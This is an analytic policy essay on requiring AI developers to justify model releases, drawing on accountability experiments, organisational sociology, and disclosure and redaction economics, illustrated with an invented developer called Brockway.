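A release justification resembles the process condition because readers see the argument long before they can know whether the release was safe. If the tournament's results carry over, judging companies on their written arguments may teach outsiders more than it improves the decisions. However, the result depends partly on how Chang and colleagues calculated the process score, and they acknowledge that they could test only one version of each system. A score that rewards links and frequent updates encourages visible activity, and a regulator could make the same mistake by rewarding companies for the number of tests they list.

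The tournament provides weaker evidence on whether accountability is better than none. Forecasters with no accountability did worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for an outcome-accountable group on the same separate website. But the researchers warn that the two groups were not well matched, because the unaccountable forecasters had no training and received no feedback. Training probably explains little of the difference, because outcome-accountable forecasters did equally well without it. The lack of feedback could explain more, since people who never learn how their forecasts turned out have little chance to improve.

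Outcome accountability would be hard to apply to catastrophic risk. Forecasters in the tournament's outcome group received accuracy scores about three times a month, but an AI developer might release several dangerous models before one contributed to a disaster, and until then its executives would have no sign that they were deciding badly. Successful precautions can also make a sound warning look mistaken, as Tetlock and Mellers note. OpenAI found no strong evidence that people had misused GPT-2, which could have meant that its fears were exaggerated or that the gradual release had worked.

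Regulators could instead ask for predictions about smaller events that happen sooner. Brockway might publish its estimate of the chance that outsiders will find a reliable way past the filter within three months. After a dozen such predictions, readers could see whether the company was habitually overconfident. The European code comes close, since companies have to name the conditions under which their justification would no longer hold, but they don't have to estimate how likely those conditions are.

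Companies would have an incentive to choose easy predictions. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of H. J. Heinz, a food company whose division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from one year to the next. The managers produced steady growth by changing the timing of shipments and paying early for services, at a cost to the company as a whole. An outside body would therefore have to set the questions for AI developers.

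### How well the findings have held up

The research since 1999 supports a modest effect that does not always appear. In *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen (2019) reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and organised the findings by theme. They found that accountability had many desirable effects on individual decisions, but cautioned that the results do not always transfer to public administration. Tetlock and Vieider were working on a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of results, by 2011, but no published pooled estimate for the whole field is known.

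The closest recent counterpart to the murder-case experiment is *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, a Dutch study from 2022. Participants judged whether the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation had mismanaged it. They read 18 pieces of evidence, half of them incriminating, under time pressure and without taking notes. Accountability made no difference among the first 86 participants, who were students, or the next 77, who were professional regulators. Some participants had missed or ignored the sentence telling them that someone would assess their judgement.

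For a third sample, made up of 85 judges and other legal professionals, the researchers made the duty to explain harder to overlook. The accountable participants now expected to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors in a workshop. They remembered more of the evidence correctly and made fewer factual errors, but they were no more likely than the others to weigh the arguments against each other instead of merely listing them. The study was small and found the effect only after a change of method, so it offers tentative support for the original result.

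In two experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017), participants learned to make numerical judgements from several clues and had to justify some of their answers, which the researchers selected at random. Having to justify answers changed neither the accuracy of the judgements nor how people arrived at them, but participants were less confident about the answers they had to justify. The researchers discuss whether their form of accountability was too weak.

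Both studies suggest that a mild or easily forgotten duty to explain a decision does little to make it more careful. At an AI company, a clause in a compliance manual might not affect the chief executive's decision to release a model, but expecting to defend the release in person before a panel of experts might. This is an inference from small experiments, but acting on it would take little effort.

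### From students and forecasters to executives

The Dutch researchers report that 83% of the accountability studies took place in the laboratory and 73% used students. They also cite the 2019 review, which found that accountability consistently affects students more than professionals. Students may be more willing to do what an experimenter seems to want. Accountability therefore probably affects experienced executives less than Tetlock's early results suggest.

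Experienced decision-makers still need accountability, though. The regulators in the Dutch study made about half as many factual errors as the students, but the order of the evidence influenced them at least as much. Experts can know the details of a case better and still give too much weight to the evidence they read last.

The tournament's forecasters were closer to executives in their level of education. According to Chang and colleagues, 94% had completed four years of higher education and 58% had postgraduate training. But the experiments put no one under the pressure a chief executive faces. A forecaster who changed an estimate from 70% to 40% lost at most some pride, while a chief executive who comes to doubt a model may have to disappoint customers, postpone revenue and let a rival launch first.

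In *Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising agencies, professional staff took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability did not always lead them to rely on the most accurate information, and could make them favour information acceptable to the people they answered to. An AI executive answers to the public and also to investors and a board, whose approval may seem more urgent.

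The experiments also tested individuals, who often expected to speak for themselves. Tetlock and colleagues had their accountable participants sign their names to make them feel more responsible. A company's justification may have dozens of contributors and no named author. Executives could assume that the safety committee will answer for the analysis, while the committee assumes that the executives will answer for the decision. A rule requiring the person who approved the release to sign the reasons and answer questions about them would be closer to the conditions in the experiments.

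The finding about timing probably transfers best to executives, because the reason for it has little to do with being a student. An executive who has announced a launch date has more to lose by changing course than a student who has ticked a box on a questionnaire. The size of the effect is much less certain. An improvement seen in a short experiment could disappear over months of meetings, or grow if executives remember being embarrassed by the last release.

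### How a release justification compares

The table applies the conditions to a rule that would require developers to publish their reasons for a release, as the July 2025 version of SB 53 would have done. The assessments are inferences, since nobody has measured how executives respond to such a rule.

| Condition | Assessment | Why | What a rule could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| People learn of the duty before they decide | Depends on the rule | Executives know the law in advance, but may fix the launch before anyone drafts the reasons | A dated draft before the company commits to a launch date |
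| They don't know the audience's views | Not met | Investors, customers and safety groups have often made their preferences clear | Reviewers whom the regulator chooses after receiving the draft |
| The audience is well informed | Depends on the rule | The public may see only summaries, while a regulator can receive more detail | Access to the full evidence for independent specialists |
| The audience is interested in accuracy | Depends on the rule | Some readers mainly want publicity, commercial information or grounds for a lawsuit | Reviewers who check the company's earlier predictions |
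| The audience is interested in how the company decided | Depends on the rule | A published argument may leave out rejected options and internal disagreement | Questions about both, put to the person who approved the release |
| The audience is entitled to ask | Met in law | A statute creates the duty, although executives may still resent it | The same questions for every developer |

The requirement that the audience's views be unknown is the hardest to meet. A company that publishes its reasons addresses many groups at once, and its executives can predict most of their reactions, so they may write for the group that matters most to the business. Reporting to a regulator, as the European code requires, is closer to the experimental condition at first, because the company doesn't yet know what the officials will accept.

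That uncertainty is likely to fade with every report. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most laboratory studies of process accountability did not know which methods their judges would approve of, whereas organisations usually have established standards. People who know the standards can follow them without thinking, even when the standards are poor. A regulator that publishes detailed guidance on what makes a good justification makes its rules fairer and easier to follow, but it also tells companies what to write. It could counter this by publishing the standard of evidence but varying the reviewers and their questions for each model.

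## When having to explain a decision makes people conform or defend themselves

People who expect to explain a decision don't always examine it more carefully. Some adopt the view they think their audience favours (the acceptability heuristic). Others have already decided and look for arguments to support their choice (defensive bolstering). Tetlock and colleagues found both responses in a 1989 experiment in which people prepared to justify their political opinions to a stranger. A duty to publish reasons could therefore improve release decisions or make them worse, although no known study has tested this at an AI company.

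### Adopting the audience's view

Participants rated four policies on seven-point scales, on which a higher score meant a more liberal opinion.

Among people who wrote down their thoughts before giving their ratings, those answering in confidence gave an average rating of 4.80. The average was 5.49 for those who expected a liberal listener and 4.37 for those who expected a conservative one. Their notes also shifted toward the expected listener's politics, although the researchers had promised to keep the notes confidential. People expecting a liberal wrote an average of 2.00 liberal thoughts per issue, compared with 1.49 for people expecting a conservative.

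Participants who gave their ratings before writing down their thoughts hardly shifted towards their listener's opinion, averaging 4.71 for a liberal listener and 4.67 for a conservative. They should have shifted as much as the others if people changed their opinions automatically to save themselves the effort of thinking, as the researchers had predicted. Tetlock and colleagues concluded that the others had made a real effort to see the issues as their listener did, and had moved towards the listener's opinion in the process.

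More time to think therefore does not reliably prevent conformity. Suppose the chief executive of Brockway, the invented company with the biology model, knows that investors want the model on sale by spring. Given an extra week to think, the executive may spend it trying to understand the investors' case and end up sincerely agreeing with them.

An unsympathetic audience doesn't always make people self-critical either. Most participants were liberal, and liberals who expected to face a conservative were less self-critical than conservatives who expected to face a liberal. The researchers attribute this to the liberal atmosphere around the study. By analogy, if nearly everyone at a company favours releasing a model, staff might prepare an answer to an outside critic without seriously considering that the critic could be right.

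### Defending a decision already taken

The evidence for defensive bolstering comes from the participants who gave their ratings before writing down their thoughts. The table compares the average complexity of their thoughts, on the researchers' 1-to-7 scale, with that of participants who wrote first.

| Expected listener | Thoughts written before the ratings | Thoughts written after the ratings |
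|---|---|---|
| None (answers in confidence) | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone with unknown views | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

People's thinking became simpler only when they had already given their ratings and expected to justify them. Among people who had already given ratings, those who expected to justify them scored lower on complexity of thinking than those whose answers were confidential. When answers were confidential, people scored about the same whether or not they had already given ratings.

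The differences are small, and all the averages are near the bottom of the scale, but participants had committed themselves only by marking rating scales. Tetlock and colleagues also describe a 1979 experiment by Fox and Staw that comes closer to an executive's position. Participants in that experiment were most likely to put more resources into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board.

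### Too much weight on irrelevant facts

Accountability can also distort the judgement of people who are trying hard to be fair. In *Accountability*, Tetlock and Boettger (1989) asked 160 students to predict another student's average grade. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned that he was cheerful, played tennis or racquetball a few times a month and had never dated anyone for more than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of a separate group had rated each of these extra facts as useless for the prediction.

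The researchers measured how far each prediction was from the university average of 3.0. Students who answered in confidence made predictions 0.58 points from the average when they knew only the hours, and 0.32 points from it when they also had the useless facts. Among students who expected an interview about their impressions, the useless facts reduced the distance from 0.62 to 0.11, which means they had almost stopped using the hours, the only relevant fact they had.

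Their notes suggest why. One participant took cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and another took the short relationships as evidence of emotional instability. Accountable students also reacted more strongly to relevant additional facts, so they were using more information of both kinds without being any better at telling which was useful. Their predictions were bolder when the relevant facts supported what the hours of study implied, and more cautious when the facts contradicted it.

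Tetlock and Boettger offer a more charitable explanation. People don't usually mention irrelevant things in conversation, so the students could reasonably assume that the experimenter had included the tennis for a reason. An executive deciding on a release will probably make the same assumption about a long report from trusted colleagues. If Brockway's report puts the three successful attacks on the filter among chapters on the model's politeness, languages and exam results, a conscientious executive may give the attacks too little weight.

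### Choosing what is easy to defend

Having to give reasons can also favour options that are easy to argue for. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) asked 372 students to choose between products. He promised some confidentiality and told the rest that their choices would appear in a booklet under their names, and that they might have to justify those choices in class.

In one task, Simonson had students choose between a beer with a quality rating of 65 for $1.90 and a beer rated 75 for $2.80. He gave some students a third option, also rated 75 but priced at $3.10. Hardly anyone has a reason to buy the third beer, and it doesn't help anyone judge whether better quality is worth another 90 cents. Yet among students who answered in confidence, 67% chose the $2.80 beer when the third beer was on the list, compared with 64% when it wasn't. Among those who might have to justify their choice,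 the share was 87%, compared with 73%.

Simonson argues that people who don't know their audience's tastes look for a reason that any audience would accept. Classmates may disagree about price and quality, but none can deny that $2.80 is a better price than $3.10 for the same beer. In another of his studies, 100 students expected such a choice to be easier to justify and less likely to be criticized.

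Brockway's executives must choose between launching now and waiting two months for a better filter. If someone adds a third option, launching now with a weaker filter, the original launch plan looks responsible by comparison, although the case for waiting is as strong as before. A rival's product with a weaker filter can have the same effect in a published justification. The rival's model matters for estimating how much risk Brockway would add, but its weaker filter doesn't show that Brockway's is good enough.

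Simonson also expected accountable people to prefer the middle option of three. They did in a pilot study with 147 students, but the difference in the main study was not statistically significant. Students thought a middle option would attract less criticism, but not that it would be easier to justify. It is therefore possible, but not established, that a company would choose a limited release, halfway between full access and none, because it looked moderate.

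Hall and colleagues list other costs that researchers have linked to accountability, including wasted resources, flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age. Many of the findings are old, and some may not hold up. In *Does holding decision-makers accountable make them less loss averse?*, Rollwage, Häusser and Schulz-Hardt (2023) tried to explain why accountability reportedly makes people less prone to an irrational fear of losses, but found no such effect in two experiments. Their result is a reason not to rely heavily on any single experiment, though it doesn't refute the findings about irrelevant facts or convenient options.

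### Professionals who answer to different people

Company staff usually answer to a boss and to others in their profession, and can guess what both want to hear. *Do the Right Thing*, a 1999 study, examined advertising agency staff in this position. They first gave their private opinions of 12 advertisements, then received research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. The study varied how informative the research was and how accountable staff expected to be for their predictions.

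Accountability made the departments differ more in how much they relied on the data. When they were accountable, research and account staff, whose supervisors tend to prefer numbers, relied on it more, while creative staff, whose supervisors tend to value empathy and personal judgement, relied on it less. The study calls this "policy bolstering", because people defended their own department's way of deciding. Accountability also made staff more confident in their predictions, whether or not the predictions were accurate.

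Accountable staff did use their own judgement more when the research was uninformative, and in that respect they were more discriminating than the students who tried to predict grades. But their confidence is worrying. In Tetlock and Boettger's experiment, accountability made students less sure of themselves. Perhaps professionals gain confidence because they can fall back on a method their colleagues respect.

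AI companies may have a similar division between safety researchers who trust laboratory tests and product managers who trust feedback from early customers. If each group has to justify its advice to its own superiors, both may become more certain and disagree more by the time they meet to discuss the release. The chief executive would then receive two confident recommendations and learn little about the weaknesses of either.

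### When a company explains itself

In the experiments, the same person formed the opinion and expected to give reasons for it. A company can divide these tasks among dozens of people. No known study has followed a release justification through an AI developer, so the effects of this division can only be inferred.

If the executives decide first and another team then writes the justification, the writers have to defend a decision already made. They may be less attached to it than the executives and more willing to admit a weakness, but this helps only if they can get the decision reconsidered. Anthropic's policy has specialists draft the risk report before the executives decide, which is a better order. But the specialists still know who will read the draft first, and if the chief executive obviously wants to launch, they may adjust their conclusions to fit before the public sees anything.

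Lawyers then edit the text. Brockway's biologists might write that three successful attacks in 200 are tolerable because each took a trained biologist about a day. A cautious lawyer could change this to "testing indicated that our safeguards were effective against the large majority of attempts". The new sentence is true and carries little legal risk, but it gives an outside biologist nothing to dispute. Legal review that only changes the wording probably weakens the justification, and executives who expect it know they will never have to defend the original claim. Review probably improves a decision when it sends people back to the evidence. For example, a lawyer might ask, as a well-informed critic would, how the company can prove that each attack took a day.

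A fixed launch date is more damaging because it recreates the conditions in which Tetlock and colleagues found defensive bolstering. Once the sales team has told customers and marketing has booked its campaign, anyone who finds a problem has to argue for breaking a promise, though Brockway's executives may regard the date as a scheduling detail. The company might even quietly change its framework if it stands in the way of the date. A provisional date that only a few managers know would commit the company much less.

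Investors, regulators, customers and critics may all read the published document, and no single position pleases them all. This could encourage self-criticism, but the company could also write vaguely enough for each group to find what it wants. Experiments with a single listener cannot show which response is more common.

A company may also try to change what its readers think. Tetlock told Government Executive that leaders in a democracy ultimately answer to the public, but have far more money and other resources to manipulate the public's views than the public has to resist. He was talking about government, but a large AI developer has a comparable advantage over most readers of its system cards, since it can brief journalists, publish its own research and choose which tests to emphasise.

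### Decoupling and structural secrecy

Sociologists have two explanations for why an organisation's documents may not match its decisions, and neither depends on individual psychology. John Meyer and Brian Rowan proposed the first, decoupling, in a 1977 article. They argued that organisations adopt many formal procedures because society expects them to, but that following these procedures strictly would often get in the way of the work. Organisations therefore keep the procedures largely separate from daily work and avoid inspecting that work too closely. Schools, for example, check teachers' certificates carefully but seldom check what happens in the classroom. Nobody has to lie for this to work, because people assume in good faith that their colleagues are doing their jobs.

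A justification decoupled from the release decision would satisfy the law and reassure customers while the launch followed the commercial timetable. This separation would be useful to the company, so managers would resist attempts to tie the decision to the document.

Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy comes from *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Vaughan concluded that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although many people believed they had knowingly broken them to keep to the schedule. Over several years, engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the rubber seals in the rocket boosters as normal. Reports about the seals became shorter as they moved up the hierarchy, and the most senior officials who approved the launch never heard that engineers had objected the night before.

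On this account, important information gets lost because specialists know different things and busy people rely on summaries. At Brockway, a tester's ten-page memo about the three attacks might become a paragraph in the safety committee's report and then a green box on the chief executive's slide. The executive could then sign a misleading justification while sincerely believing it.

The two accounts call for different remedies. If the justification is decoupled, the company benefits from the gap, so outside inspection and penalties are needed. Penalties do less against structural secrecy, since executives can't disclose a problem that never reached them. California's ban on false statements, for example, doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith. Letting testers speak directly to the people who decide would help more. Anthropic's practice of giving its board the internal criticism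 along with the report could have a similar effect.

Internal records could show which explanation fits a particular release. If the chief executive read the full memo about the attacks and launched on the planned date without discussing it, decoupling is the better explanation. Structural secrecy is more likely if the memo never went beyond the safety committee. Outsiders don't have AI developers' internal records, and both processes could operate in the same company.

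### Justifications that nobody has thought through

A company used to need at least one person who understood an argument in order to write it down. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that this is no longer a safe assumption. They argue that a good safety case used to be sufficient evidence that its writers understood the system, but that AI tools and pressure to move faster now threaten this link. The tools can produce documents that look coherent without anyone having understood the matter, and the pressure leaves less time for scrutiny.

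Executives could sign documents written by others long before AI, so the problem isn't new. But an employee who spends three weeks writing a justification may notice that the tests contradict each other, and can be questioned about it later. If Brockway gives its test logs to a language model and gets back forty fluent pages in a few minutes, there may be no such employee. AI could also help, for instance if Brockway used it to look for flaws in an argument that people had already worked out. Barrett and colleagues describe AI-written documents as a growing practice, but no known study measures how much of their release documents AI developers write this way.

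The paper also warns about "pathological coherence", meaning an argument that fits together because someone left out whatever did not fit. Reviewers can look for missing awkward facts, expert disagreement that the text has played down, and doubts raised in one chapter that do not affect the conclusion. Documents written entirely by people can have the same fault, as British investigators found in the safety case for the Nimrod military aircraft.

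As a remedy, Barrett and colleagues propose that the person who takes the decision should write a Personal Understanding Statement. In it the decision-maker claims to understand four things well enough to decide:

- the argument that the system is safe
- the system and the setting in which people will use it
- the decision and what follows if it is wrong
- why the choice is framed in this way and not another

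The decision-maker supports the claim by showing they can explain the argument, challenge it, and predict how it would change if the evidence did. Brockway's chief executive might have to say which parts of the case for release would still hold if an attack took ten minutes instead of a day. Other tests include defending the case without AI help and responding to a plausible but logically flawed automated argument. Questions about the framing could expose a convenient third option like the one in Simonson's beer experiment.

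Under the proposal, executives can rely on specialists for technical details they don't understand, if they explain why they trust those specialists. They also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. Not knowing how a test works internally may be harmless if only its result matters. But if the decision depends on something an executive can neither understand nor justify leaving to others, that is a reason under the proposal not to decide yet.

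The evidence that this would improve decisions is thin. The team tried the method on an invented robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and on the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They report that working through the questions changed the decision, the design of the system and the safety argument. But they were assessing their own method, and nobody took the tests they devised for decision-makers. An executive could also ask an assistant or an AI model to write the statement. Live questioning by someone who knows the subject would be harder to delegate.

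### Writing the reasons early

A simpler proposal is for the company to write down its reasons before it commits itself, and to record any objections. The experiment by Tetlock and colleagues offers some support for early writing, but only for people who didn't know their listener's views. When people did know them, those who wrote first were the ones who changed their opinions to match. An early draft addressed to a chief executive with obvious preferences could therefore encourage conformity. Writing for a reviewer whose opinion the drafters can't predict would be safer.

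The content of the draft matters too. Participants in the experiment wrote down their thoughts on an issue, without having to argue for one side. If Brockway's staff begin by drafting "why we are releasing this model", they have already taken a position, and drafting early achieves little. They could instead set out the options, the evidence for and against each, and what they would need to learn before choosing.

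No known trial has tested whether recording dissent changes release decisions, so the case for it is only an argument so far. If the report includes an objection in the objector's own words, the objection can't be reduced to a green status box on a slide, and the person who signs has to answer it or visibly ignore it. But lawyers may advise against keeping a record that a claimant could use in court, and employees may hesitate to put their names to an objection that could delay the company's most important product. A company could also collect a few mild objections as a formality. The record would be more credible if the objectors could confirm to an outside reviewer that it contained their strongest points.

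## Why competing developers withhold their reasons

A company that has thought its decision through may still not want to publish its reasons, because its rivals will read them. Economists have studied this choice since the early 1980s, mostly for companies deciding what to tell investors. In theory, companies should disclose because buyers treat silence as bad news. They may still stay silent if disclosure would help competitors, or if some companies have a good excuse for silence and others can pretend to have one. Studies of American companies that redact their contracts suggest that both happen. No known study has tested these explanations on AI release decisions, so applying them to developers is an inference.

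### What a rival could use

Rivals care most about the parts of a release justification that save them work or reveal the company's plans. If Brockway described how it trained its biology model to refuse dangerous questions, a competitor might save months of experiments. If Brockway wrote that a better filter was two months away, the competitor would know roughly when to expect the next version.

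The table separates the sensitive parts from the rest. The assessments are inferences.

| Part of the justification | What a rival could do with it | What the company could publish instead |
|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Copy the technique or the choice of data | How far training reduced dangerous answers |
| Evaluation techniques | Copy the tests, or train a model to pass them | What the tests measure, the results and who ran them |
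| Safeguard design | Copy the filter (attackers could also look for gaps) | How often testers got past it, and with how much effort |
| Timing | Launch first | The options the company considered, without dates |
| Computing power | Estimate the company's costs and its next model | Whether the model is more capable than earlier ones |
| Expected benefits | Learn which customers want the product and court them | The kinds of use that justify the risk |
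| The risk the company accepts, and what would change its mind | Very little | The full statement |
| Who decided, and who objected | Very little | The full statement |

The last two rows contain the core of a public justification. A rival can't use them to build anything, but they can still embarrass the company. A competitor's sales staff could quote Brockway's three failures in 200 to a nervous customer, but that figure wouldn't help the competitor make a better filter. Economists use the term proprietary cost for what a company loses when rivals learn from its disclosure. A company that wants to hide an embarrassing fact has an incentive to describe it as commercially sensitive.

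Companies in other industries mostly withhold specifics. *Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) lists prices, specifications, deadlines and milestone payments among the details that companies remove from contracts. Brockway could likewise keep its filter's design secret and still explain why it found three successful attacks tolerable. Its decision not to wait for the better filter is harder to explain safely, because the reason was the two-month delay, which is the very detail it would need to keep secret. The company could say that a better safeguard was "in development", but readers could not judge from that whether waiting would have been reasonable.

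### Why silence should look bad

*Essays on Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 2001) traces the argument that companies will disclose voluntarily to the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. They assume that a seller knows a product's quality, the buyer doesn't, and the seller can stay silent but can't lie. A sensible buyer will suspect that a silent seller is hiding something and will offer less.

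Suppose that each developer's case for releasing its model has a quality x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Customers value a developer at x if it publishes its case, and at the average of the silent developers if it doesn't. If only developers above 0.5 published, customers would value the silent ones at 0.25. Any silent developer above 0.25, such as one at 0.4, would then do better by publishing. Once those developers had published, the average of the rest would fall to 0.125, and more would want to publish. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until every developer has published except perhaps one at exactly 0, which would gain nothing by publishing.

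If AI developers behaved like this, a legal duty to publish reasons would be largely unnecessary, because the market would already punish silence.

### The cost of informing rivals

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that unravelling stops early if disclosure is costly. Let publishing cost a developer c, measured on the same scale as quality, so that a developer that publishes ends up with x − c. If every developer below some threshold T stays silent, customers value the silent ones at their average, T/2. A developer exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

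T − c = T/2, so T = 2c.

With c = 0.1, the threshold is 0.2. A developer at 0.15 would end up with 0.05 if it published and 0.1 if it didn't, so it stays silent. A developer at 0.3 would end up with 0.2 if it published and 0.1 if it didn't, so it publishes. With c = 0.5, the threshold reaches 1 and nobody publishes, because even a developer with a perfect case would end up with 0.5, the same value customers assume for every developer when they know nothing.

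Silence is therefore weaker evidence against a developer when disclosure costs more. At c = 0.1, a silent developer is in the worst fifth, while at c = 0.5 its silence is no evidence. An outsider who finds no reasons in Brockway's system card doesn't know how high Brockway's cost is, and Brockway has an incentive to say it is high.

Developers also have a shared reason to prefer silence. Publishing moves customers' esteem from weak developers to strong ones, but the average stays at 0.5. If publishing takes 0.1 from each developer that does it (c = 0.1), four-fifths of developers publish, and developers lose an average of 0.08. Smith points out in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford lecture notes, that a company in this position would prefer to commit in advance to never disclosing. Even an industry of only careful developers might therefore lobby against a duty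 to explain.

But a company's loss may benefit everyone else, as Smith also notes. If a rival copies Brockway's filter, Brockway loses an advantage and the rival's customers get a safer product. A duty that applied to all developers would also let Brockway read its rivals' reasons. Such an exchange would probably hurt the developers with the best safeguards and help those with the worst.

### When some silence is legitimate

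Ronald Dye gave a different explanation in 1985 that holds even if disclosure costs nothing. Some managers have no information to disclose and can't prove that they have none. Investors can't tell them from managers who are hiding bad news, so they can't assume that every silent manager has the worst possible news.

In the case of AI, a developer might have tested its model on a government's classified material, or be bound by a contract with a customer. Suppose that 20% of developers truly cannot publish, whatever the quality of their case, and that the other 80% can publish for free. The silent group then consists of

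- the 20% who cannot publish, with an average quality of 0.5, and
- those of the other 80% who are below the threshold T, with an average quality of T/2.

Customers value a silent developer at the average of this mixed group, and a developer at the threshold must again do equally well either way:

T = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8T × T/2) / (0.2 + 0.8T)

Multiplying out gives 4T² + 2T − 1 = 0, so T is about 0.309. The developers who could publish but choose not to are 0.8 × 0.309, or about 25%, of all developers. Altogether, about 45% of developers are silent, and more than half of those are withholding reasons they could publish.

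Customers credit all developers that withhold their reasons with an average quality of 0.31, because they can't tell which ones have a real excuse. Developers with a real excuse average 0.5, while those that are hiding average about 0.15. Being grouped together lowers the honest developers' rating and raises the others', so honest developers should want someone to check the excuses.

Even if few developers have a real excuse for not publishing their reasons, many others can withhold weak reasons by claiming the same excuse. If a share p of developers cannot publish, the same calculation gives a threshold of T = √p / (1 + √p). With p at only 1%, the threshold is about 0.09, so about 9% of all developers can pass as part of that 1%. Narrowing the permitted excuses would help, but the threshold would fall by a smaller proportion than p.

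Redactions raise the same problem. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, among other things, and if outsiders can't tell whether a redaction hides the design of a filter or a failed test, a developer with a failed test has a reason to call it a trade secret. An inspector who could read the full text would prevent this by confirming what kind of information was redacted, without publishing the secret. In the example, developers with a real excuse would then rise to 0.5, and the rest would all publish again because silence would look bad.

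### What companies redact in practice

The best evidence on real redactions comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which requires companies that sell shares to the public to file their important contracts for investors to read. Companies may black out passages whose disclosure would harm them competitively, as long as the passages are not material (roughly, important to investors). In *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022) call these two conditions "inherently contradictory", since information that would help a competitor often matters to investors too.

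Verrecchia and Weber (2006), in *Redacted Disclosure*, found that companies in competitive industries were more likely to redact, as the theory of proprietary costs predicts. But companies making losses were also more likely to redact, which could mean that some were hiding bad news. When companies redacted, their shares became harder to trade, and the gap between buying and selling prices widened in a way that suggests traders feared dealing with someone better informed.

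Boone's research with Ioannis Floros and Shane Johnson supports the more innocent explanation. They studied 2,199 companies that first sold shares to the public between 1996 and 2011, and found that about 40% had redacted at least one contract. The companies that redacted tended to be younger, spend more on research and face more competition. Redacting cost the original owners money, because they sold their shares too cheaply. The price rose about seven percentage points more on the first day of trading than at comparable companies. Over the next three years, however, the redacting companies were more profitable than others in their industries and their sales grew faster, which suggests that many of them did have something worth protecting.

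Bao, Kim and Su (2022), in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, tried to separate the two motives. They estimated how much bad news a company's managers were withholding by looking at the bets placed against it by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. The larger these bets, the more often the company asked to redact information in the following quarter. Companies that made requests when the bets were large later performed worse, while those that made requests when the bets were small later performed better. This is the mixture Dye described, in which companies with good reasons for silence make it easier for those without them to stay silent too. Companies were more inclined to hide bad news if they faced less risk of lawsuits and if large investors monitored them less closely.

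At that time companies still needed the SEC's permission to redact, so official review had not stopped them from hiding bad news. In April 2019 the SEC began letting companies redact without asking first. SEC commissioner Jackson (2019) objected that companies were already redacting information that the market or company insiders considered important, which he thought showed the need for careful review.

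Thompson and colleagues compared filings before and after the change. Companies redacted 23% more often afterwards, according to *Redacted* (SMU Cox, 2023), an article from Yoon's business school. Managers and other insiders also traded more in their own company's shares after it filed a redacted contract than after a complete one, and this difference grew after 2019. This suggests that the hidden passages mattered, since insiders would otherwise have had no particular reason to trade.

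Two doctoral dissertations from 2026 complicate this result. Alferov's *The Impact of Change in the Legal Definition of Confidentiality* used a longer period and found that the increases in both redaction and insider trading shrank. Han's *The Unintended Consequences of Deregulating Confidential Treatments* found that after 2019, redaction had less to do with how much competition a company faced and more to do with how needlessly complicated its other filings were. Perhaps the end of prior review changed what companies hid more than how often they hid it. But these are comparisons over time, and the pandemic began less than a year after the rule changed, so other causes are possible.

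It is fairly well established that companies use confidentiality exemptions both to protect secrets and to hide bad news, but much less certain that they redact more when nobody reviews their redactions first.

AI developers can withhold information less visibly than these companies. The companies redact contracts that already exist, so the black bars show investors that something is missing. A developer writes its release justification for publication and can leave out an awkward reason without any visible redaction. The summaries that SB 53 requires also don't show what was left out. Counting the redactions in system cards would therefore miss much of what developers withhold.

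### How far the theory fits AI developers

The basic theory assumes that whatever a company discloses is true. This is reasonable for test results that an outsider can check, but less so for reasons. Verrecchia describes other theories in which a company may be vague but may not lie. It could promise earnings of "at least" $1 a share, for example. Buyers can defeat this tactic by assuming the worst that the words allow. If Brockway wrote that its filter had stopped "the large majority" of attacks, a reader who took this to mean 51% would give the company a strong incentive to publish the true figure of 98.5%. If most readers are more trusting, Brockway loses nothing by being vague.

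The unravelling argument also assumes that everyone knows the company has the information. A developer that never ran a test has no bad result to hide. Verrecchia notes that a company can sometimes do best by committing never to learn something it would later be tempted to disclose at a cost. For an AI developer, this could mean skipping the test most likely to go badly. A law that requires companies to publish their test results without specifying which tests to run could therefore discourage testing.

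Treating the cost of disclosure as fixed is another simplification, because the developer with the best safeguards has the most to lose if others copy them. Smith mentions a 1990 model by Alfred Wagenhofer in which a company discloses news only if it is moderately good, because very good news would provoke a harmful reaction from someone else. If AI developers behave this way, the best will be silent along with the worst, and customers who treat all silence as a bad sign will misjudge the best.

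Theorists disagree about whether competition makes companies more open. Verrecchia contrasts work on companies facing a possible newcomer, which found that competition encourages disclosure, with work on companies already competing with each other, which found that it discourages disclosure. AI developers face both kinds of competition. The studies of redacted contracts suggest that competition increases secrecy, but Verrecchia warns that results in this field depend heavily on each theorist's assumptions. The thresholds of 0.2 and 0.309 illustrate how the incentives work and are not estimates of how many AI developers are hiding something.

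Developers may also gain from being seen as careful. If publishing its reasons brings a developer a benefit b as well as the cost c, the threshold falls from 2c to 2(c − b). With c = 0.1 and b = 0.05, only the worst tenth of developers stay silent instead of the worst fifth, and once b is as large as c, every developer publishes. Smith reports that managers disclose bad news more often than the standard theory can explain, perhaps to build a reputation for being forthcoming or to avoid lawsuits over staying silent. Before any law required it, OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to publish their reasoning, so they presumably expected some benefit.

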